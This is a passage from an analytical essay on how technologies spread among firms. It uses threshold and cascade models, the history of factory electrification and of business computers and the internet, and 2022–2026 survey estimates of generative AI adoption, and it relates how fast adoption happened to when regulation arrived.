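Almirall and colleagues took their networks from standard mathematical families, assumed the tenfold advantage of adopters, and set the parameters near the tipping point so that differences between treatments would show. They did not fit the model to real firms, and they make no forecast for any industry.

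### How one industry can set off another

The same reasoning applies between industries. Suppose software companies (industry A) have started to use a technology and insurers (industry B) have not. Among insurers, 5% adopt whatever others do, and the thresholds of the other 95% run evenly from 20% to 100%. Insurers pay more attention to each other than to software companies, so each compares its threshold with a weighted average:

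exposure = 0.7 × adoption in B + 0.3 × adoption in A

As long as exposure is below 20%, only the first 5% adopt. Above that, the share of insurers willing to adopt is

0.05 + 0.95 × (exposure − 0.2)/0.8

If half of industry A has adopted, exposure is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%. Only the insurers that have already adopted have thresholds that low, so adoption in B stays at 5%.

If A is at 60%, exposure is 21.5% and B rises to 6.8%. This raises exposure to 22.7%, which brings B to 8.3%, and so on in ever smaller steps. To find where it ends, write b for adoption in B and look for the level at which the share willing to adopt equals the share that has adopted:

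b = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.7b + 0.18 − 0.2)/0.8

Multiplying out gives b = 0.02625 + 0.83125b, so b = 0.02625/0.16875, or about 16%. The table gives b for other levels of adoption in A.

| Adoption in A | First exposure in B | B after 1 round | B after 5 rounds | B after 10 rounds | B settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 21.5% | 7% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| 80% | 27.5% | 14% | 37% | 49% | 58% |
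| 100% | 33.5% | 21% | 62% | 85% | 100% |

Insurers do not react until adoption in A passes 55%. An analyst who watched A go from 10% to 50% would find no effect on B and might conclude that the industries were unconnected. Beyond 55%, each percentage point in A eventually adds 2.1 points in B. About 0.36 of a point comes from insurers reacting directly to A, and the rest comes from insurers reacting to one another.

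A large eventual change can still take many rounds. With A at 80%, B takes eleven rounds to reach 50%. If insurers reconsider the decision once a year, when they set their budgets, this takes eleven years, and authorities that take three and a quarter years to respond have plenty of time. If insurers reconsider every quarter, it takes less than three years, and those authorities respond too late.

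Firms also put off decisions they are ready to make. Young allows for this by assuming that only a fraction of the firms whose threshold has been met adopt in each round. If that fraction is one half, B reaches 50% after 22 rounds instead of 11, but still settles at 58%. This delay gives overseers more time before adoption reaches the same final level.

The weights matter more. If insurers gave their own industry a weight of 0.9 and A a weight of 0.1, their exposure would be only 14.5% even after every firm in A had adopted, and adoption in B would stay at 5%. An industry that gives little weight to other industries can therefore remain at low adoption indefinitely, even when everyone else uses the technology, as long as its own thresholds don't change.

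### Thresholds that need no imitation

A firm may also have a threshold that does not depend on other firms. It buys the technology once the cost falls below what it thinks the technology is worth. Griliches explained the spread of hybrid corn largely this way, with farmers switching sooner where the seed was more profitable.

If the price falls steadily, adoption follows an S-curve, as in the first section's example of an AI service that became $10 cheaper every year. But a large, rapid price cut can make adoption sudden. Suppose the value of an AI system varies across insurers in a bell curve with a mean of $100,000 a year and a standard deviation of $20,000. If the supplier cut the price from $140,000 to $90,000 in a single year, adoption would jump from 2% to 69%. Regulators would have as little time to respond as in a cascade, even though the insurers were reacting to the price and not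 to one another.

In practice the two kinds of threshold interact. A lower price makes adoption worthwhile with fewer others on board, so it reduces the thresholds in Granovetter's model. An improvement in the technology that appealed to many firms at once would do the same. Suppose a price cut lowers the threshold of every insurer in industry B, where adoption had stalled at 5%, by 5 percentage points. Adoption then climbs to 30%. Only about 4 of those 25 points come directly from the price cut, and the rest come from insurers following one another. A chart of prices and adoption would make it look as if the price cut had directly caused the whole rise.

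### Telling a cascade from its adoption curve

Both kinds of threshold produce S-curves for the same reason. Thresholds differ between firms, and often most of them lie near the middle of the range. As costs fall or adoption rises, a few firms reach their thresholds first, then the large group in the middle, then the last few. The shape of the curve reflects how the thresholds are distributed, so it gives little evidence of whether falling costs or rising adoption caused the spread.

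Young looked for finer differences that survive however much firms vary. If firms adopt independently and merely take time to act, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on, so there is no S-curve at all. For contagion, including the Bass model, the telling quantity is

growth in adoption / (s × (1 − s))

where s is the share that has adopted. Young proved that in a contagion model with some outside influence this ratio always falls over time, even if every firm has different rates of outside influence and imitation. It also follows that adoption cannot accelerate after it passes 50%. In threshold models the ratio can rise, and acceleration can continue well beyond the halfway point.

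The earlier example with a standard deviation of 13 easily passes this test for thresholds. The ratio rises from 0.2 between the fourth and fifth rounds, when adoption is about 7%, to nearly 2 between the tenth and eleventh, when adoption starts from 45%. Contagion at constant rates could not produce such an increase.

Other curves are harder to tell apart. Young plots two that look almost the same, one from a Bass model and one that no contagion model of this kind could produce, and only the ratio distinguishes them. Calculating the ratio requires accurate figures for growth over short intervals while adoption is still low. AI surveys whose questions change and whose results differ by tens of percentage points cannot provide those figures. Young calls the method "certainly no substitute for having good micro-level data".

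A rising ratio would in any case rule out only contagion at constant rates. It would not prove that firms were reacting to each other, because a price that fell faster and faster could have the same effect. In *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, Kandler and Steele (2009) found that the typical adoption curve is consistent with either social learning or differences in firms' or people's own thresholds. The typical spatial pattern of adoption was also consistent with both, and they conclude that researchers need additional information about the setting to tell the two apart.

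When firms that know each other adopt AI at the same time, they may be responding to a common cause rather than to each other. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street look coordinated when they all put up their umbrellas, but each is responding to the rain. The release of a much better AI model could similarly lead many firms to adopt at once.

Records of when each firm adopted, and after contact with whom, would help separate the explanations, as would data on the price each firm faced and the gain it expected. A change that affects only some firms is especially useful for this. Suppose a subsidy for industry A raises adoption there from 60% to 80%, while prices in industry B stay the same. If adoption in B then rises and nothing else caused the increase, B is responding to A. In the example above, adoption in B would eventually rise by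 42 percentage points, but by only 7 in the first round, so a study that stopped after one round would detect the influence but measure only a sixth of its eventual effect.

Thresholds are difficult to measure before people act. Granovetter describes how David Dozier tried to estimate them from data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model predicted far better than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. Granovetter urges caution because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the women adopted.

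Firms may also misjudge how many others have adopted. Granovetter points out that if early adopters keep quiet, many people's thresholds may already have been passed without their knowing it. Some firms presumably hide their use of AI from customers and competitors. Requiring them to disclose it would give regulators better data on adoption, and could also speed up adoption by showing hesitant firms how many others had gone ahead.

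## Electric power in American factories, 1890–1930

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used electric motors to run machinery in 1883. Motors then took about 35 years to supply half the power that drove machines in American factories.

The figures come from census data in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. They give the capacity of electric motors as a share of all the horsepower driving machinery, not the number of firms using them. The last column gives the share's growth rate between census dates, as r in the logistic formula.

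| Year | Electric share of factory power | r since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | – |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 0.29 |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 0.19 |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 0.12 |

A logistic curve fitted to the figures for 1899, 1909 and 1919 has a growth rate (r) of 0.155 per year. That gives a takeoff time of about 14 years, from 10% around 1903 to 50% around 1917. Including the 1929 figure lengthens it to about 16 years.

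Early growth was a poor guide to how quickly motors would spread. An analyst who calculated r from the first two figures would have expected motors to reach 50% in 1909, but they had reached only 25% by then.

Counting factories instead of horsepower gives a faster takeoff, at least in one industry. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron 2025) uses reports that manufacturers made to the state of North Carolina. The share of cotton mills using any electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, and a logistic curve through those two points has a takeoff time of about ten years. These shares include mills that still ran partly on steam or water, as 29% of the electrified factories did.

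### From one motor to many

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order.

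The first manufacturers to electrify replaced only the engine. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts, using cheap power from a dam upriver.

Factories next adopted group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in the early 1890s. Group drive kept most of the belts, but a department could now shut down its own shaft when it had no work, and architects could put workshops in separate wings that a long shaft could not easily have reached.

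Unit drive gave every machine its own motor, which removed the shafts and the power wasted in turning them. In tests at the US Government Printing Office that Devine describes, unit drive used 12% less electricity per printed impression than group drive when all 13 presses were running. With only five running, it used over 40% less, because group drive had to keep turning the shafts for the idle presses.

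The larger benefit was a new layout. Manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth across the factory. Overhead cranes could move loads through the space that belts had filled. Walls and roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, which made it practical to build light, single-storey plants. The Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building, and its chief electrician reported a 15% increase in the pressroom's output.

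Engineers were debating unit drive by the 1890s, but Devine concludes that it did not become the main form of electric drive until after the First World War. Nobody collected comprehensive figures, so he infers this from trade journals, textbooks and the falling average size of motors. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines from a single motor, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines built for belts. In 1926, a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for some uses.

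### Why factory owners waited

Energy made up about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. One manufacturer of safes that moved to a new plant with group drive estimated that it used 20 to 25% less coal. Even at the top of both ranges, that saving would reduce total costs by less than 1%. The large gains came from reorganising the factory, which was expensive for manufacturers that already had one.

Suppose an old steam-powered mill costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric mill with the same output costs $113,000 a year, made up of $88,000 in running costs and $25,000 in interest and depreciation. The steam mill's owner has already paid for it, so keeping it saves $13,000 a year. A newcomer has to pay for a new mill either way. If a new steam mill also costs $25,000 a year in interest and depreciation, its total is $125,000, so the newcomer builds the electric one. The old owner switches only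 when repairs push the steam mill's running costs above $113,000, or when electric mills become cheaper or more productive.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the slow adoption before the 1920s to this kind of calculation. Damron's data on individual mills support this explanation. Electricity became the main power source in new mills before it did in mills generally, and after 1915 the great majority of new mills opened with it. Among existing mills, those running only on water were slower to switch than those running only on steam, probably because water cost so little once the wheel was in place.

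Nineteen of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919 did not use electricity. Three of these had bought an existing factory instead of building one, and five were in towns with no other electrified mill. Those five suggest that some owners may also have delayed because they had no power line to connect to.

Partial conversion to electricity brought little benefit. Damron found that output per worker was about 11% higher in fully electrified mills than in mills without electricity, but only about 1% higher in partly electrified mills, and the 1% difference could be due to chance. Better-run mills may have been more likely to convert fully, so electricity may not explain the whole gap. A comparison of the same mills over time found that electrification raised output per worker by about 10%.

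### A cascade or a common response to cheaper power

Jovanovic and Rousseau traced the electric share of horsepower in 15 manufacturing sectors. Adoption was very rapid between 1899 and 1919 and slowed afterwards. The ranking of sectors changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between 1899 and 1909 and 0.89 between 1909 and 1919, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that all sectors adopted electricity at much the same time, whereas some sectors took up computers long before others.

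They also found that the sectors differed most around 1919. This need not conflict with the conclusion, because a small difference in timing produces the largest gap when adoption is near its midpoint. If two sectors follow the same logistic curve five years apart, with r = 0.155, their shares differ by less than 4 percentage points when the average is about 5%, and by 19 points when it is about 50%.

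The sectors electrified together, at different speeds and in a fairly stable order. If adoption in one industry had triggered adoption in the next, the late industries should have stayed near zero until the early ones passed some critical level. The simultaneous rise looks more like a common response to something that reached every sector, although figures ten years apart could miss a lag of a few years.

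Cheaper power is the most likely common cause. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries in American urban counties between 1890 and 1940. Industries that had used much more power before electrification adopted more electricity than other industries everywhere, but by 1920 the gap had grown about 10% more in counties within 70 km of an early hydroelectric station than in counties farther away. In 1947, the earliest year with reliable prices for manufacturers, factories beyond 70 km still paid about one cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference of roughly half the average price.

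Evidence from other countries also suggests that ignorance of the technology was not the main obstacle. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) estimates that factories in Britain, Germany and Japan electrified 10 to 15 years later than American ones. In 1925, British and German manufacturers used about as much electricity per worker as American manufacturers had in 1912. Yet Siemens-Halske, a company with German roots, competed to electrify an American textile mill in 1893.

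Factories that adopted electric power influenced one another, partly through its price. Utilities began to install steam turbines around 1900. Larger turbines produced cheaper electricity but needed many customers, so each factory that connected helped make power cheaper for the next. Utilities also recruited customers directly. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them free of charge. The share of factories' motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919.

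If a government had banned motors in the textile industry, utilities would have had fewer customers and other industries would probably have paid more for electricity. Electrification thus had some of the feedback that a cascade requires, but not the speed. Its r of 0.155 is almost the same as in the first section's example of slow accumulation. Electrification also shows that firms can speed up each other's adoption without imitating or even knowing about each other, if they share a supplier whose costs fall with scale.

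### Why productivity rose late

American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before the end of the First World War, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause common to nearly all of manufacturing.

From 1989, the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) describes the arrival of a general-purpose technology as a "regime transition". Businesses need new buildings and equipment, workers need new skills, and managers and governments need new forms of organisation and regulation. Each of these is worth less without the others, so putting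 them all in place usually takes decades. On this view, American factories had bought motors well before 1919 but could not get the full benefit until they had rebuilt around them.

David and Wright credit the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than they had been a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise work. The surge may also have been less sudden than it looks, since Ristuccia and Solomou date the start of the acceleration in American output per worker to about 1906.

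Fiszbein and colleagues dispute the idea that reorganisation caused the delay. They found that the gains came quickly near hydroelectric stations. A station within 70 km had raised output per worker in power-intensive industries, relative to less power-intensive ones, by about 4% by 1900 and about 11% by 1920. Factories there were also reorganising within a decade of electricity's arrival, with more capital per worker and a wider range of occupations. When the researchers compared industries nationally, without accounting for location, the gains appeared only in 1930, as in David's account. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable power.

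The disagreement affects whether electricity is a good precedent for AI. If missing power lines caused most of the delay, it is a poor one, because most firms can already reach AI models over the internet. If the cost of rebuilding factories caused most of it, firms with working software and trained staff may likewise put off the cost of switching to AI.

The evidence supports the view that both explanations played a part. Fiszbein and colleagues show that firms could reorganise quickly where power was cheap, which weakens the claim that reorganisation must take decades. But their method measures differences between industries and places, so it cannot show how much of the national surge came from electricity. Their findings also do not explain why new mills in North Carolina electrified before old ones, whereas the cost of replacing a working factory does.

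A second dispute is whether electrification reliably raised productivity growth. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost. Fast adoption of AI would therefore not guarantee the productivity gains that David expected from computers.

### Safety codes, product testing and utility commissions

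Organised work on electrical safety began while few factories used electric power. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill founded the Chicago testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which examined electrical products for fire insurers. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that electricity reached 1% of horsepower in the median manufacturing sector that same year. Insurers, engineers and architects agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897, when electricity supplied about 3% of factory power.

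The code came 14 years after the first factory motor but about 20 years before the 50% mark. It was early because motors spread slowly, not because it was written quickly. The people who wrote it had also learned about the danger of fire from electric lighting, before motors were common. Insurers had a reason to act because they paid for the fires.

State control of prices came later. Devine dates the system of territorial monopolies under state regulation to 1907, when New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions authority over electric utilities. By then electricity's share of factory power was about 18%, and it reached 50% about ten years later.

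State regulation probably sped up adoption. According to David and Wright, political changes let utilities largely escape the control of town and city governments, which helped them combine local systems into regional networks. State-regulated utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17, and more manufacturers switched to purchased power.

Neither the safety code nor the rate commissions dealt with the effects of electrification on factory work. In the 1920s, textile workers complained of the "stretch-out", in which managers made them tend more machines. Damron found that electrification raised the wages of the best-paid men and women in cotton mills by about 3 to 5%, with no clear change for the lowest-paid. An inspector in 1897 could spot a badly insulated wire, but these effects would hardly have been visible in mills where a motor still turned the old shafts.

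## Computers and the internet in American business, 1971–2001

Unlike electric motors, computers entered some American industries a decade or more before others. Jovanovic and Rousseau measured computers and software as a share of all capital (buildings, equipment and software) in 62 American industries. By 1975 this share had passed 5% in six of them. Some others invested little in computers until after 1985.

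Jovanovic and Rousseau date the computer era from 1971, when Intel introduced its first microprocessor and the median industry's share reached about 1%. By the same standard, the electric era began in 1894. The spread of electric power in factories stopped accelerating by about 1905, 11 years into its era, while the spread of computers didn't stop accelerating until about 1997, after 26 years.

The comparison is limited because the two measures differ. Motors could eventually drive nearly all of a factory's machinery, but computers could not make up nearly all of an airline's capital, because it will always need aircraft. In 2001, computers and software still made up less than a tenth of American capital. No level of this share corresponds to adoption by half of all firms, so it gives no takeoff time. It is closer to a measure of depth of use, since a firm with a single computer adds almost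 nothing to it.

The industries that led in 1971 mostly still led 30 years later. The rank correlation between the 1971 and 2001 shares was 0.68, compared with 0.72 for electricity between 1899 and 1929.

Industry totals cannot show whether late industries adopted computers because of the example of early ones, such as banks and telephone companies, or because computers became cheaper. Adoption stayed low in the late industries while the early ones moved ahead, so computers appear to fit the idea of a cascade between industries better than electricity does. But affordable personal computers appeared in the 1980s, and industries that had found mainframes too expensive may have been reacting to the lower price.

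### Why falling prices can delay adoption

Adjusted for quality and inflation, the price of computers fell by a factor of about 10,000 between 1960 and the end of the century, or roughly 21% a year. The price of electricity fell only by a factor of about ten over the twentieth century. Even so, computers spread more slowly than electricity had. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that electrical technology may have been more profitable, or that the fall in computer prices may have given firms a reason to wait.

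Suppose a computer system costs $100,000, never wears out and saves a firm $15,000 a year. The interest rate is 5%. If the price is stable, the firm should buy at once, because the system costs only $5,000 a year in interest. Now suppose the price falls by 20% a year. By waiting a year, the firm loses $15,000 in savings but pays $20,000 less for the system and avoids $5,000 in interest, so it comes out $10,000 ahead. In general, it should buy only when

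yearly saving > price × (interest rate + yearly rate of price decline)

Here that means a price below $15,000/0.25 = $60,000, which the system reaches after three years. If the price were stable, the same firm would pay up to $300,000. A price falling by 20% a year takes about seven years to drop from $300,000 to $60,000, and throughout that time the system would be worth more to the firm than it cost.

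Firms can also stop waiting suddenly. If the price stopped falling, every firm that had been waiting for it to fall further would have a reason to buy immediately. Adoption would then jump without any firm imitating another.

This reasoning applies to things a firm buys once. A factory paid for electricity as it used it, so one that connected early still benefited from later price cuts. Firms mostly pay for AI by the month or by usage too, so falling prices give them little reason to delay subscribing. Rebuilding a claims department around AI is more like buying a computer in 1975. If better models will make the work cheaper next year, a firm may be better off waiting.

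### From a research network to a business necessity

The internet reached most large workplaces much faster than computers had. Its main American network belonged to the National Science Foundation, which restricted commercial traffic. According to the history site Living Internet, the foundation relaxed its rules in March 1991 to let companies' research arms use the network for open scholarly communication. Several commercial networks already existed alongside it. The magazine Reason dates the privatisation of the foundation's network to 1992–95. Greenstein, in *Computers and the Internet*, counts two other events as part of the internet's commercialisation: the web browser competition that began with Netscape's founding, and the entry of tens of thousands of firms into internet business.

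*Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) examined how far business use of the internet had spread by the end of 2000. It used a market research company's survey of 86,879 commercial establishments with at least 100 employees. An establishment is a single workplace, so a large firm can appear many times. The paper adjusted the results to represent all American workplaces of this size, which employed about two thirds of the workforce.

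They distinguished two layers of use. *Participation* meant having basic internet access, for uses such as email and browsing, or any more advanced investment. *Enhancement* meant building internet technology into how the business worked. To count as enhancement, a workplace needed at least two projects from a list that included online purchasing, customer service and internet-based planning software.

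Participation stood at 88.6% and enhancement at 12.6%. Counting workplaces that were only experimenting with enhancement raised the second figure to 23.2%.

| Industry | Participation | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Information and data processing | 98.0% | 33.0% |
| Computer and electronics manufacturing | 99.0% | 23.5% |
| Utilities | 99.0% | 21.1% |
| Insurance | 98.4% | 18.8% |
| Hospitals | 97.5% | 10.1% |
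| Construction | 95.9% | 9.4% |
| Restaurants and bars | 79.4% | 5.6% |
| Food and drink shops | 72.1% | 4.6% |

Insurers and hospitals were almost equally likely to be online, but insurers were nearly twice as likely to have built the internet into their operations.

Forman and colleagues knew of no other major technology, including electricity and the telephone, that had spread so quickly to so many different industries after its introduction. Their data cover only one date, so any estimate of the growth rate is rough. If 1% of these workplaces were online at the start of 1992 and the share then followed a logistic curve to 88.6% nine years later, r was about 0.74 and takeoff lasted three years. If the share was still 1% at the start of 1995, r was about 1.1 and takeoff lasted two years. Takeoff for electric motors lasted about 14 years. In both internet cases, the hypothetical authorities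 in the first section, who needed three and a quarter years after adoption reached 10%, would have finished after half of the workplaces were online.

These figures apply only to larger workplaces. Smaller businesses were less likely to be online, so takeoff among all American businesses was probably slower.

The internet spread quickly partly because most of the equipment was already in place. The average workplace in the survey had 37 personal computers for every 100 employees, and 57% had a local network. Businesses had spent decades acquiring computers, and connecting them to the internet was a much smaller step.

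Firms probably also pushed one another to adopt. Email becomes more useful as more customers and suppliers have it, and Forman and colleagues describe basic access as "table stakes", something a company needed just to do business. A cascade requires this kind of feedback. But the end of the commercial restrictions and the arrival of easy-to-use browsers affected all industries at once, and data from a single date cannot show how much adoption came from these changes and how much from firms influencing one another.

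### Why deeper use lagged behind

An insurer could give its staff email without changing how it handled claims. To let customers file claims on its website, it had to connect the site to its internal records, protect those records from intruders and change what its clerks did. Economists call this work *co-invention* because users have to do some inventing of their own to fit a general technology to their business. Forman and colleagues argue that co-invention was cheap for basic access, such as email, but often expensive for enhancement, such as online claims, whose benefits also varied more from firm to firm.

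Firms also needed outside help with complex internet projects. In *City or Country*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2004) compared urban and rural workplaces, controlling for industry and size. Workplaces in medium-sized and large cities were slightly less likely than rural ones to have basic access, but about one percentage point more likely to have reached enhancement, a noticeable difference when the average was 12.6%. They favour the explanation that the technical specialists and service companies needed for complex projects were concentrated in cities.

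The industries that led in enhancement were largely those that had led in computing two decades earlier, such as finance, utilities and electronics. Wholesale trade and water transport were exceptions because they had used computers lightly but found the internet useful for logistics. An official in 1980 could therefore have guessed fairly well which industries would build on the internet first, but would have had no idea when.

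The same rough calculation for enhancement gives an r of about 0.3 if 1% of these workplaces had reached it at the start of 1992, and 0.44 if 1% had reached it at the start of 1995. Takeoff would then last between five and seven and a half years, and half of these workplaces would reach enhancement between 2005 and 2007. Even that may be too fast, since the early growth of electric motors also suggested that they would spread sooner than they did.

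### Do technologies now spread faster?

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, has studied how new technologies spread, using data on 31 technologies in 139 countries. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?* defines the adoption lag as the number of years between a technology's invention anywhere and its first recorded adoption in a particular country.

For most technologies nobody recorded the date of first use in every country. In the working paper behind the figures, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimated it from the way use grew later. Their model assumes that growth is fastest just after a technology arrives and then slows. In a simplified version, where T is the number of years since arrival and a is a constant for each country,

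ln(use) = a + ln(T)

In the model, use grows at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of years since the technology arrived. If telephone use in a country is growing by 10% a year, telephones arrived about ten years ago, and if it is growing by 5%, they arrived about 20 years ago. The lag is the time between invention and arrival. Two countries with the same growth rate may still have very different levels of use. In the model, this difference comes from a, the *intensity of use*. The full model also allows for income and long-run trends.

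Fink and colleagues report that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match their detailed results, which include only two technologies invented after 2000. These are third- and fourth-generation mobile networks (3G and 4G), with average lags of seven and two years. The downward trend is clear either way, with some large exceptions.

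| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, years | Intensity of use relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The last column shows the intensity of use in developing economies, as Fink and colleagues interpret their estimates. That intensity averaged 53% of the level in advanced economies. The internet reached new countries about 43 years sooner after its invention than electricity did, but countries differed just as much in how intensively they used it.

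Fink and colleagues find that this gap generally widened for technologies invented before 1990 and narrowed for newer ones. However, the only newer technologies in their data are three generations of mobile networks, measured by how many people live within reach of a signal. A person with 4G coverage may not own a phone that can use it. The narrowing therefore shows that networks now spread more evenly, but it is weaker evidence that their use does. The estimates as a whole are also uncertain, since only 57% of country–technology pairs gave results precise and plausible enough to include.

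The lags also depend on what counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype from 1973, decades before carmakers sold many. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) notes that people in virtually every country were using ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. The lag would be several years if counted from the research that made ChatGPT possible.

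Even a correct arrival date is a poor guide to use across industries, because a technology counts as having arrived in a country once it has one user there. A mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 US presidential election, so the American adoption lag for computers was very short. But the median industry did not have 1% of its capital in computers and software until 1971. The delay between first use and use across industries matters more to an overseer who wants to know when insurers or hospitals will depend on a technology.

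There is some evidence that the spread of technologies within countries has also accelerated. WIPO cites a study by Van den Bulte of 31 electrical products that American households began buying between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation, but by the 1980s this time had roughly halved. Rising incomes and existing infrastructure helped. The result may not apply to businesses, though, because households can plug in a microwave oven without reorganising anything. Jovanovic and Rousseau also found that households adopted personal computers at about the same pace as they had adopted electricity.

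Technologies now reach new countries sooner, and simple uses spread quickly where the equipment is already in place. The evidence does not show a similar speedup in industry's deep use of technology, which came more slowly with computers than with electric motors.

Rules can delay a technology's arrival, too. WIPO reports that genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Once farmers could plant genetically modified cotton, it took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States and five in South Africa. Requiring approval before sale gave regulators time they did not have with the internet, which businesses could adopt without approval.

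### Privacy and data-breach laws

The National Science Foundation had a chance to set conditions while it still controlled the main network. After privatisation, lawmakers had to regulate what thousands of companies were already doing.

In October 1998, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Based on the rough curves above, 40% to 60% of larger workplaces were online when the act passed, and about 80% when it took effect in April 2000.

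In September 2002, California passed the first state data-breach law, which requires organisations to tell people when an intruder has probably obtained their unencrypted personal data. The law took effect in July 2003, two and a half years after Forman and colleagues found participation near saturation. A second Californian law, in force from July 2004, required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy.

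Both Californian laws came late relative to the spread of basic access, but fairly early relative to enhancement. If enhancement kept growing at the rates estimated above, it had reached only 23 to 30% when the breach law took effect and 29 to 40% when the privacy-policy law did. Enhancement is arguably the better measure for these laws, because a company that connects its customer records to the internet exposes more personal data than one that only uses email. However, companies had kept such records on computers for decades before they went online.

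The breach law also shows that much of a delay can come before lawmakers notice a problem. In April 2002, intruders broke into a database with the payroll records of California's state employees, including legislators. The legislature passed the law within five months. Before the law, a company that lost its customers' data usually had no legal duty to tell them, so officials had little way of knowing how often companies lost data.

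## Generative AI in firms, 2022–2026

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022. A firm needs little more than a web browser to try it. By 2026, published estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from about 25% to almost 90%.

### Who was asked, and what counted

The lowest estimate comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million American businesses in six groups and surveys one group every two weeks. It counts every business equally, whatever its size. As Allen notes, about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so the result mostly describes small businesses. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of firms had used AI in some business function, according to Census figures compiled in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied.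 Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share averaged 40.7% over six surveys, as Willison (2026) calculated from the same data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment to businesses, measures AI adoption from payment records. It counts a customer as an adopter in any month in which the customer pays for an AI product. In September 2026, 55.9% of more than 85,000 American businesses met that definition. Payment records do not depend on anyone's memory or on how a question is worded. But they miss free tools, and, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*, a company can pay for a subscription that its staff rarely use. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American firms.

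The survey of executives mentioned in the first section comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported whether their firms used AI, and 69% said they did. Central banks helped to recruit the executives in three of the four countries, so the respondents probably were executives. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which nearly nine in ten said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

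| Who was counted | What counted as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 25% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | The same | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers | Generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| US customers of a payments company | A payment for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 56% |
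| Firms in four countries | Current use, reported by an executive | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
| Organisations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Almost 90% |

Firm size explains part of the difference between survey estimates of AI adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the Census answers by employment raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%. At about the same time, the American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put adoption at 78% on the same weighting. Employment weighting therefore closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Allen considers differences in the surveys' samples and in what they count the main reason for the gap.

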